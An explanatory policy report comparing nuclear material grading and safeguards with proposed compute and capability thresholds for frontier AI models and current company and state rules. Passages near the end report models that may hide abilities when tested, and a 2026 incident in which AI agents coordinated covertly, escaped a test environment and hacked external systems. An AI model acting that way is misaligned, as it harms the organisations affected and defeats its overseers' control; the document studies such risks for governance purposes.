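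On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors from Iran.

The agency had last checked Iran's uranium stocks on 17 May. In its September 2025 report, which has the same title as the May one, the IAEA estimated that Iran held 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on the day the bombing started, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 percent. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) adds that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60 percent material, so the estimate for that material rests mostly on measurement. The 60 percent material contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran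 also had about 6 tonnes enriched to up to 5 percent. This was ordinary low-enriched uranium by grade, but it contained up to 300 kg of uranium-235, and as much as two-thirds of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade had already been done.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. They probably did not destroy the most highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Breakout time depends on the number of working centrifuges, which has almost certainly fallen, and on the uranium stockpile, which nobody outside Iran can now verify.

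Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, signed an agreement in Cairo in September to restart inspections, and cancelled it in November. That winter, inspectors still visited every undamaged facility except one in the early stages of construction, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). But Iran gave them no access to the damaged sites, where the highly enriched uranium had been. In February 2026 the agency saw on satellite images that vehicles were regularly using the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but it could not find out why.

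Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that a ceasefire followed on 8 April and that a memorandum on 18 June promised a nuclear agreement within 60 days, but the August deadline passed without one. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station in the quarter before the November board meeting. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, so inspectors are checking the least worrying uranium in the country. The agency aims to detect missing highly enriched uranium within a month, and it has not met that goal for a year and a half.

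Iran declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. IAEA inspectors planned to visit it the next day but have never seen it. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the facility is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Neither side seems close to ending the dispute. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The four Western powers on the board call this stonewalling. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) quotes the head of Iran's security council as refusing to give up "a single atom" of the country's enriched uranium. On 6 December the foreign minister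 said Iran was still ready to negotiate if Washington was sincere.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iran enriched most of its uranium where inspectors could measure it, but Iraq hid its enrichment programme. Iraq belonged to the treaty and passed its inspections throughout the 1980s, and inspectors discovered the programme, which was large, only after the Gulf War of 1991. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA staff had visited regularly. Their job had been to check the material that Iraq declared, and grading cannot help control material that inspectors don't know about.

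Iraq also tried to make a bomb from material that inspectors knew about. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its research reactor fuel and build the weapon before the agency noticed, but the war interrupted the work. France and the Soviet Union had supplied the fuel for peaceful research. The 20 percent export limit had originally addressed the danger that a country would divert such fuel to weapons.

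The IAEA's members responded by widening what inspectors could ask for. A state must now submit the design of a new plant as soon as it decides to build, rather than, as was normal before, 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement from 1997, also gives inspectors information about, and access to, places where a state has declared no nuclear material. More than 140 states now apply the protocol, but Iran stopped applying both it and the early design rule in February 2021. The agency says that without the protocol it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material.

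North Korea's case exposed a different gap. The nuclear categories cover plutonium strictly, but only once it exists. North Korea made the plutonium for its first bombs in a small reactor at Yongbyon that runs on natural uranium, which is unenriched and so ranks at the very bottom of the enrichment scale. In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. A 1994 deal froze the reactor but collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

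*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) studies how well different arrangements could govern AI. It rates the IAEA as strong on accountability but strained on its ability to correct the problems it finds. Any member can leave the treaty on 90 days' notice, and punishment depends on the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto. This assessment is fair for both Iran and North Korea, where poor measurement was not the main problem.

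### Reactor fuel and stolen uranium

Grading has succeeded most clearly in research reactors. The American conversion programme of 1978 had to fit enough uranium-235 into cores of fixed size. At lower enrichment, the same amount of uranium-235 comes with several times as much uranium-238, so engineers had to develop denser fuels that packed more uranium into each plate.

By the mid-2020s, the NNSA counted more than 100 research reactors and isotope plants that had switched to low-enriched uranium or shut down. Working with other governments, it had also removed or disposed of more than 7 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and more than 30 countries had given up all but traces of their highly enriched uranium. The 7 tonnes is a substantial amount compared with the nearly 18 tons that the United States had exported. But it is tiny compared with the world's roughly 1,200 tonnes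 of highly enriched uranium, nearly all of which belongs to states with nuclear weapons and is not subject to international inspection.

The theft record is also encouraging, though harder to interpret. States have reported more than 4,000 incidents to the IAEA's trafficking database since 1993. Most concern lost or stray radioactive sources, and only about 350 have a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use. Public records describe about twenty seizures of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, many involving a few grams.

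One of the largest cases was in Prague in 1994, when police found 2.7 kg of uranium enriched to almost 88 percent. That is about a tenth of a significant quantity, though slightly more than the minimum in Hafstad's formula. Like most of the serious cases, it dates from the years after the Soviet collapse, when many sites had poor fences and even poorer records of their nuclear material. At a plant in Podolsk in 1992, an engineer took about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in portions small enough to pass as normal processing losses. The material was graded correctly, but the plant's record-keeping was too loose for that grade's controls to protect it.

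Seizures are also a poor guide to how much thieves have taken, because they include only the cases where someone got caught. In several cases the sellers said their goods were samples from a larger supply, though they may have been lying. But nobody is known to have built a bomb from stolen material in eighty years.

### How much of the credit belongs to grading

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine states have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. Several other states abandoned nuclear weapons or programmes, but their reasons had little to do with the categories of nuclear material.

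South Korea and Taiwan stopped their nuclear weapons programmes under pressure from the United States, which both relied on for defence. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the war in Angola wound down and its government prepared to end apartheid. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan handed over Soviet weapons in return for money and security assurances. Libya bought centrifuge designs and parts on the black market but still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003, which suggests that building one is very hard.

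Grading deserves more credit for helping governments direct their effort. The 20 percent enrichment line gave reactor engineers a definite target and helped guards and inspectors identify the few tonnes to worry about most. It also made some conduct easier to interpret. Iran could explain uranium enriched to 20 percent as fuel for its research reactor in Tehran, but it had no comparable civilian use for hundreds of kilograms enriched to 60 percent.

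These benefits depend heavily on enrichment plants being scarce. A country that buys reactor fuel at 5 percent and has no centrifuges cannot raise it to weapons grade, even though two-thirds of the enrichment work is already done. Iran was able to enrich uranium to weapons grade because it had built centrifuges over two decades.

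## What in AI could stand in for the enrichment level?

Either training compute or the dangerous abilities that testers find in a trained model could stand in for the enrichment level. Outsiders can estimate compute before a model exists, but it becomes a worse guide to danger every year. Test results are a much more direct guide, but evaluators have no common scale for them and can miss dangerous abilities.

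### Counting training compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers also call its weights parameters. For a standard model, they estimate training compute as

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

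Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the threshold of 10²⁶ in California's law on frontier models.

Hardware gives a second way to estimate the same number. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do at most 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If the chips average half that speed, 10,000 of them would finish the example in about 84 days. Compute is attractive as a measure mainly because an inspector who knew how many chips a data centre had, and how long they ran, could check a developer's figure without seeing the model.

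Counting operations is less straightforward than measuring enrichment. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N should include only those. Chips also work faster with less precise numbers, so two developers could report different totals for similar work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would use the raw total or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Regulators could settle most such problems by writing a standard.

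The number of models above each threshold is harder to establish. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, reported in May 2026 that more than 30 models were above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the research group Epoch AI. Fewer have passed 10²⁶, but outsiders cannot give a firm number because developers often keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI finds some of the models above the European threshold by searching public leaderboards for scores as good as those of models known to exceed it. In those cases the researchers infer compute from ability, whereas a regulator wants to use compute to estimate ability.

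*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicts that the number of models above fixed compute thresholds will grow quickly, reaching 103 to 306 above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a steadier number. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, it would capture about 15 new models a year, according to the forecast. That would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but a model would no longer be covered once competitors had built much bigger ones, even though it was as dangerous as before.

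### How a fixed line erodes

The MIRI draft cites an estimate of how quickly better algorithms undermine a fixed threshold. Historically, the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. After t years, what once took C operations takes C / 3ᵗ. For a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, this gives:

| Years later | Compute for the same ability | Position |
|---|---|---|
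| 0 | 10²⁶ | At California's line |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Above the EU's line only |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Barely above the EU's line |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Below both lines |

If the enrichment needed for a bomb fell from 90 percent at this rate, ordinary reactor fuel, at 3.3 percent, would be weapons-grade after three years.

A regulator could cut the compute threshold to a third of its level every year so that it keeps covering models of the same ability. But the rules would then reach ever smaller developers and cheaper hardware, and the MIRI researchers warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too. They doubt that anyone could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to try.

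A yearly average also hides sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Regulators could plan for a steady decline, but would have little warning of another such jump. The trend also describes general performance, and the compute needed for one dangerous skill, such as planning an attack on a power grid, may fall at a different rate.

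### Work that the count misses

The formula covers the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding it when it solves a problem or completes a task. This later training can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that experts disagree about whether a threshold should count later training, and whether it should count the compute a model uses once it is in service. California's definition includes later training, while the MIRI draft sets a separate, lower limit for it.

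Compute used at run time is harder to fit into any threshold on training. A model uses about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. Working through 100 million tokens would take the example model about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly two-millionths of its training compute. Yet that many tokens can let a model try many approaches and correct its mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used budgets of 100 million tokens in its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives the cost of one such test as about $85 with one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model.

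Two users of the same model can get very different results depending on how long they let it run, even though its training compute is the same for both. The MIRI researchers acknowledge this as a weakness of their plan and trace it to OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before answering.

Despite these gaps, Epoch AI still calls training compute a useful proxy for capability, because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a compute threshold as an "initial filter", an easy way to find the models that deserve a closer look. Such a filter can be useful even if it flags some harmless models. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious error, and efficiency gains make it more common over time.

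### Two proposals for tiers

Some proposals use compute for much more than filtering. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, would regulate AI systems above a "Danger Threshold" and prohibit them above a higher "Moratorium Threshold", with both thresholds initially defined by compute. The later MIRI draft has the same basic structure and gives numbers for the thresholds.

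| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

In the monitored band, a developer would hand over its training code and data for review before starting. Inspectors from the United States and China would be on site and both have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that the run used only techniques on an approved list. If the model began to show worrying abilities, the treaty's technical body could order a pause.

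The prohibition begins at a tenth of the EU's threshold. It would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴, both of which anyone can already download. The MIRI researchers chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they consider setting it too high far worse than setting it too low. They compare their approach to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits below what navies already had and made them scrap ships. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately for up to thirty days. Keeping the change for longer would require the agreement of the United States and China.

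The plan also limits hardware. Outside monitored sites, nobody could own a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half its maximum speed, such a cluster would take about four years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so a secret training run from scratch would be very slow. The hardware limit is a weaker barrier to further training, because the cluster would reach that limit in about five months. If training efficiency tripled each year for three years, the same cluster could match today's 10²⁴ model in under two months. The draft's limits on research are meant to prevent such gains.

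The MIRI researchers say they would rather limit training based on the resulting model's abilities. They settled on compute because nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training, and they want to prevent a dangerous model from being created.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) starts from three properties of the AI system: autonomy (how independently it acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle), and intelligence (how well it does them). A chess program is extremely good at one task but can do nothing else, so it poses little risk. In Aguirre's view, the combination of all three properties would let AI replace people and escape their control.

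Aguirre's tiers depend on how many of the three properties a system is strong in. A system weak in all three would face no special rules, and oversight would increase with each property in which a system is strong. A final tier, prohibited until governments agree otherwise, would cover systems that are strong in all three and exceed a compute cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ operations a second when running. The second figure is the full speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. Because the cap applies to running as well as training, it covers some of the work that a training threshold misses.

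Aguirre's tiers describe loss of control better than a single number does, but they are less suited to misuse. A program that designed toxins might be very good at that and useless at everything else, so it would count as strong in only one property. Autonomy and generality also have no agreed unit, so deciding whether a system is "strong" in either would require judgement, as the US Department of Energy's attractiveness levels do. Aguirre's numerical threshold for training is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, although both proposals aim to prevent uncontrollable AI. Experts disagree far less about uranium, where they argue over whether the line should be at 10, 12 or 20 percent.

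### Building a test for a dangerous ability

The alternative is to test what a finished model can do. Evaluators first decide which harm to test for and which tasks an attacker would have to complete to cause it. They turn those tasks into exercises that they can run safely and score. Then they give the model tools, time and a budget, usually switch off its safeguards so that refusals do not hide its abilities, and run each exercise several times. Finally, someone has to decide what score counts as dangerous.

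*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, for example, describes three sets of exercises. The simplest test single skills, such as finding a flaw in a program or avoiding detection. The second set requires the model to carry out a whole attack and recover when a step fails. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59 percent of the time on this set, compared with 27 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The third set, called FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware and sorts its challenges into four grades from Easy to Elite.

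| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 percent | 63 percent |
| Medium | 15 percent | 30 percent |
| Hard | 17 percent | 39 percent |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |

The newer model is clearly better, but scores did not fall steadily as the difficulty grade rose. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Uranium enriched to 60 percent is always closer to a bomb than uranium at 20 percent, but a model that solves Hard challenges may still fail Medium ones. A legal threshold at "Hard" would therefore not cleanly separate stronger models from weaker ones.

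A model that completes an attack in a test has the ability, but one that fails may still have it, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. The Decoder reports that AISI cautioned its tests may slightly understate the abilities of open-weight models, because nobody had tuned those models for the tests. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and hold back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists both hidden abilities and awareness of tests among the things the company may have underestimated.

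Chance can also make a model look less capable than it is. If a model fails all 12 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 22 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. An attacker who can try a hundred times would probably succeed at least once even at a much lower rate.

### The UK's hardest cyber test

AISI's main hacking tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that experts build with a chain of weaknesses. The model has to work through the chain from an initial foothold. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company.

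AISI then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no way in left deliberately by its designers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the details.

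| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the top level in the company's scheme for cyber risk.

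The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. A real company with an alert security team would be a harder target, so the 12 out of 12 result does not show how often the models would succeed against one.

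The comparison between models is more informative. All three were almost certainly trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU's compute threshold puts them in the same class. In the test, however, one model never got in and the other two always did. No compute threshold now in law could have distinguished them this way, and that distinction matters most for deciding how tightly to guard a model.

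But Zero Energy is already much less useful as a measure. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Once a model wins every time, the test cannot show how much better the next one is. Capability tests therefore become outdated too, though more safely than compute thresholds, which make dangerous models look ordinary once they are out of date. Passing an outdated test still shows that a model has reached at least the level the test was built to measure.

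### When the tests run out

Evaluators face a harder problem when they have to show that a model is not dangerous. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this problem in three 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers Anthropic's February report. Anthropic wanted to establish that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of the company's entry-level researchers, because a model that automated AI research might speed up progress dangerously. The model scored too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to rule this out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

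METR found that the survey could not support the conclusion. The lowest risk employees could choose was a "<50% chance" that the model would be able to replace a junior researcher within three months, which could mean anything from zero to just under half. Five people at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and one never directly answered the question. METR also objected to the threshold itself, because research could accelerate enormously without full automation if AI ran every experiment and people only chose the direction.

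METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Part of that evidence became available only after the model's release, so that part is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

The October review concerned misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and gave less credit to AI safeguards or training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods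 would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

An argument that rests on a model's limited abilities gets weaker with each new model, and it depends on tests that can still find the limit. By November there was some doubt about whether models had already passed one threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had also revised that threshold since its previous report. By contrast, two laboratories that measured the same uranium sample would rarely disagree about whether it was enriched above 20 percent.

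The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argued more broadly in 2026 that the field lacks agreed methods for measuring AI capabilities. This criticism is strongest for abilities like automated research, where the main evidence can be a staff survey. It is weaker for hacking, where a model either gets into a network or does not, and where Irregular and AISI, using different tests, both found GPT-6 Astra far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even for hacking, nobody can convert a score on one company's challenges into a result on AISI's cyber range. A law that set a capability threshold would therefore also have to name the test, and the test would have to be replaced whenever models became too capable for it to measure.

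### Matching the measure to the purpose

Compute suits rules that have to apply before a model exists. A government that wants notice of large training runs, or wants to forbid them, cannot wait for test results, but it can count chips and hours. However, the longer a ban based on compute is meant to last, the more it has to rely on controlling research.

Tested capability is a suitable basis for decisions about a finished model, such as who may use it, how securely the developer must store the weights, and whether to publish them. A strong test result should be able to raise a model's grade regardless of its training compute. A weak result is less reliable, so it should lower the grade only when other evidence also suggests the model is less capable.

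Regulators can then use a compute threshold to decide which models get tested, and they could afford to set it quite low. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, but 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra, at the median cost per run, cost about $2,000 in model usage. Staff time would add to that, but an evaluator that already has a range can test many smaller models, including efficient ones that a higher threshold would miss.

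Nuclear grades also depend on the material's quantity and form, and both have rough counterparts in AI. Quantity corresponds to the compute available for running a model, which determines how many copies can run at once and for how long. Form corresponds to how people can access the model. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, so the results are close to what someone who stole the weights could achieve. A customer who can only send requests to OpenAI's servers has the same model in a much less usable form.

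## What rules now apply to more dangerous AI models?

Developers wrote most of the grades that apply to AI models today, and they decide which grade each of their models gets. Laws in force in Europe and the United States mainly require large developers to publish safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents. The US government also reviews the most advanced models before release, but keeps its criteria secret. Three bills in Congress and a separate proposal for federal hazard levels would give the government much more control over the grading.

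### The levels that companies set

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the written policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. All twelve policies set capability thresholds and require better protection against theft of a model's weights and tighter controls on its use once it reaches one. These two requirements roughly match the two parts of a nuclear grade, protection and access.

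The companies don't all grade the same dangers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and left nuclear and radiological weapons on a secondary list for further research. Google DeepMind grouped nuclear weapons with the other weapons risks and added harmful manipulation of people. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research are the most common concerns, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concentrates on those three.

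The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy has two capability levels. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical if it could open new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs AI safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too.

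OpenAI rated GPT-5 as High for biological and chemical risk when it released the model in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that, under this rating, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests or answer them safely, ran classifiers to check for misuse in real time, and acted against accounts that broke the rules. The company now rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cyber risk. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says that OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release.

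Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets thresholds called critical capability levels. For each one, Google recommends how securely to protect the model's weights, using a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND. The framework does not list specific measures because Google expects them to "evolve substantially". This is reasonable for computer security, but it gives outsiders less to check than the fences, alarms and two-person rules that apply to a category of nuclear material.

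Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels after biosafety levels. In the 2025 version, a model reached the CBRN-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CBRN-4 covered help to state weapons programmes, and two more thresholds covered automated AI research. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that Anthropic did not explain how it had defined the thresholds and admitted it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Anthropic shared its list of worrying weapons-related abilities only with selected organisations, such as government AI institutes. Publishing a precise list could help an attacker, but keeping it private means the public cannot tell where the thresholds lie.

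| Company policy (2025 version) | Level | Trigger | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI Safety Level 3 | Significant help with mass-casualty weapons for people with basic training | Stronger security for weights; filters and monitoring for weapons requests |
| OpenAI | High | Existing routes to severe harm become more dangerous | AI safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | New routes to severe harm | AI safeguards during development as well |
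| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level | A listed ability in weapons, hacking, manipulation or AI research | Security matched to the level; review of the safety case before release |

Companies can also change what a level requires. Anthropic had promised to pause if a model reached a level whose safeguards the company could not yet provide, whatever its rivals were doing. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could leave less careful ones to set the pace of AI development. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 gave this decision as one reason for calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported that month.

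Anthropic's argument about rivals may well be right, but it supports having someone other than Anthropic set the rule. A fuel plant that cannot afford the guards required for Category I uranium is not allowed to keep that uranium, and the plant cannot cancel the requirement just because a foreign competitor ignores it.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected, and the company said it was relying on its expectations for future models and on its overall rate of progress. No nuclear category depends on an organisation's forecast of its own future output. Inspectors grade a sample of uranium by what it contains today. The nearest nuclear equivalent is breakout time, which also measures how fast an organisation could move and depends on assumptions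 about what it will do. A forecast gives earlier warning, but outsiders have little to check it against.

### One model, two grades

Companies have also begun to give some customers more access than others. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and held it back from the public while selected organisations used it to find and fix software flaws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that a "remarkable shift" in American AI policy began with that announcement. Before then, the White House had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI.

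In November Anthropic released one model under two names. According to the company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Mythos is available only to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply and are approved.

OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026. Security professionals verify their identity, or their employer applies for a whole team, and those who qualify can use OpenAI's models for defensive work that the ordinary safeguards might block. In its October 2026 policy plan, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI argues that defenders should get such access early because there is a "defender's window", a brief period when they can use advanced AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers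 have the same abilities.

Fable and Mythos are the same AI model and differ only in their safeguards and customers, so changing one into the other requires no further training. Uranium suppliers have no equivalent of this arrangement. A supplier can make highly enriched uranium safer by blending it with natural or depleted uranium, but the buyer would then need an enrichment plant to reverse the process.

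Anthropic can withdraw a customer's access the same day if it made a mistake, because the model runs on Anthropic's servers and the customer never holds the weights. The United States could not do that with the weapons-grade fuel it exported in the 1960s and 1970s, and spent decades getting it back. Grading by customer also suits cybersecurity, because defenders need much the same abilities as attackers, whereas protecting a city from a nuclear bomb does not require weapons-grade uranium.

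The disadvantage is that, even for Fable, Anthropic has to guard the weights to the standard required for Mythos, the more dangerous version, because a thief who copied the weights behind Fable would also have the ones behind Mythos.

For hacking and biology, these schemes partly fill the gap that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* found in company frameworks. However, the seller still decides who qualifies, whereas a nuclear exporter needs a government licence for each customer.

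Grading by customer also leaves out the developer's own staff and tests. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI says it had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities, and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand, and that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments. A rule that applied only when a company sold access would not have covered these incidents.

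### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets two grades of rules for general-purpose models. The lower grade applies to all of them and requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The higher grade applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of these models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

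A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that a model above the line poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can put a model below the line into the higher grade because of its abilities or reach. Capability can therefore affect a model's grade, at least in principle, although compute is a much easier test to apply. The Act separately grades uses of AI, listing some as prohibited and others as high-risk.

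California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

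New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows a similar plan but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Grade | Trigger | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model | Any such model on the EU market | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP, or a Commission decision | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
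| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | A model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Reports on new models and critical incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue over $500 million | A published safety framework that the developer must follow |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Similar to California's | A published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |

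Both states let a developer choose the thresholds for its own safety levels, then require it to follow the framework it publishes. This improves on a voluntary promise because a developer that quietly ignored its framework could face a fine. But a developer may amend its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, so SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

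The revenue test also departs from nuclear practice, which puts the same uranium in the same category whether a university or a large utility owns it. Lawmakers had a practical reason to spare small companies the paperwork, and for now only rich companies can afford the largest training runs. But as the compute needed for a given ability falls, a small company could build a dangerous model and have few or no duties.

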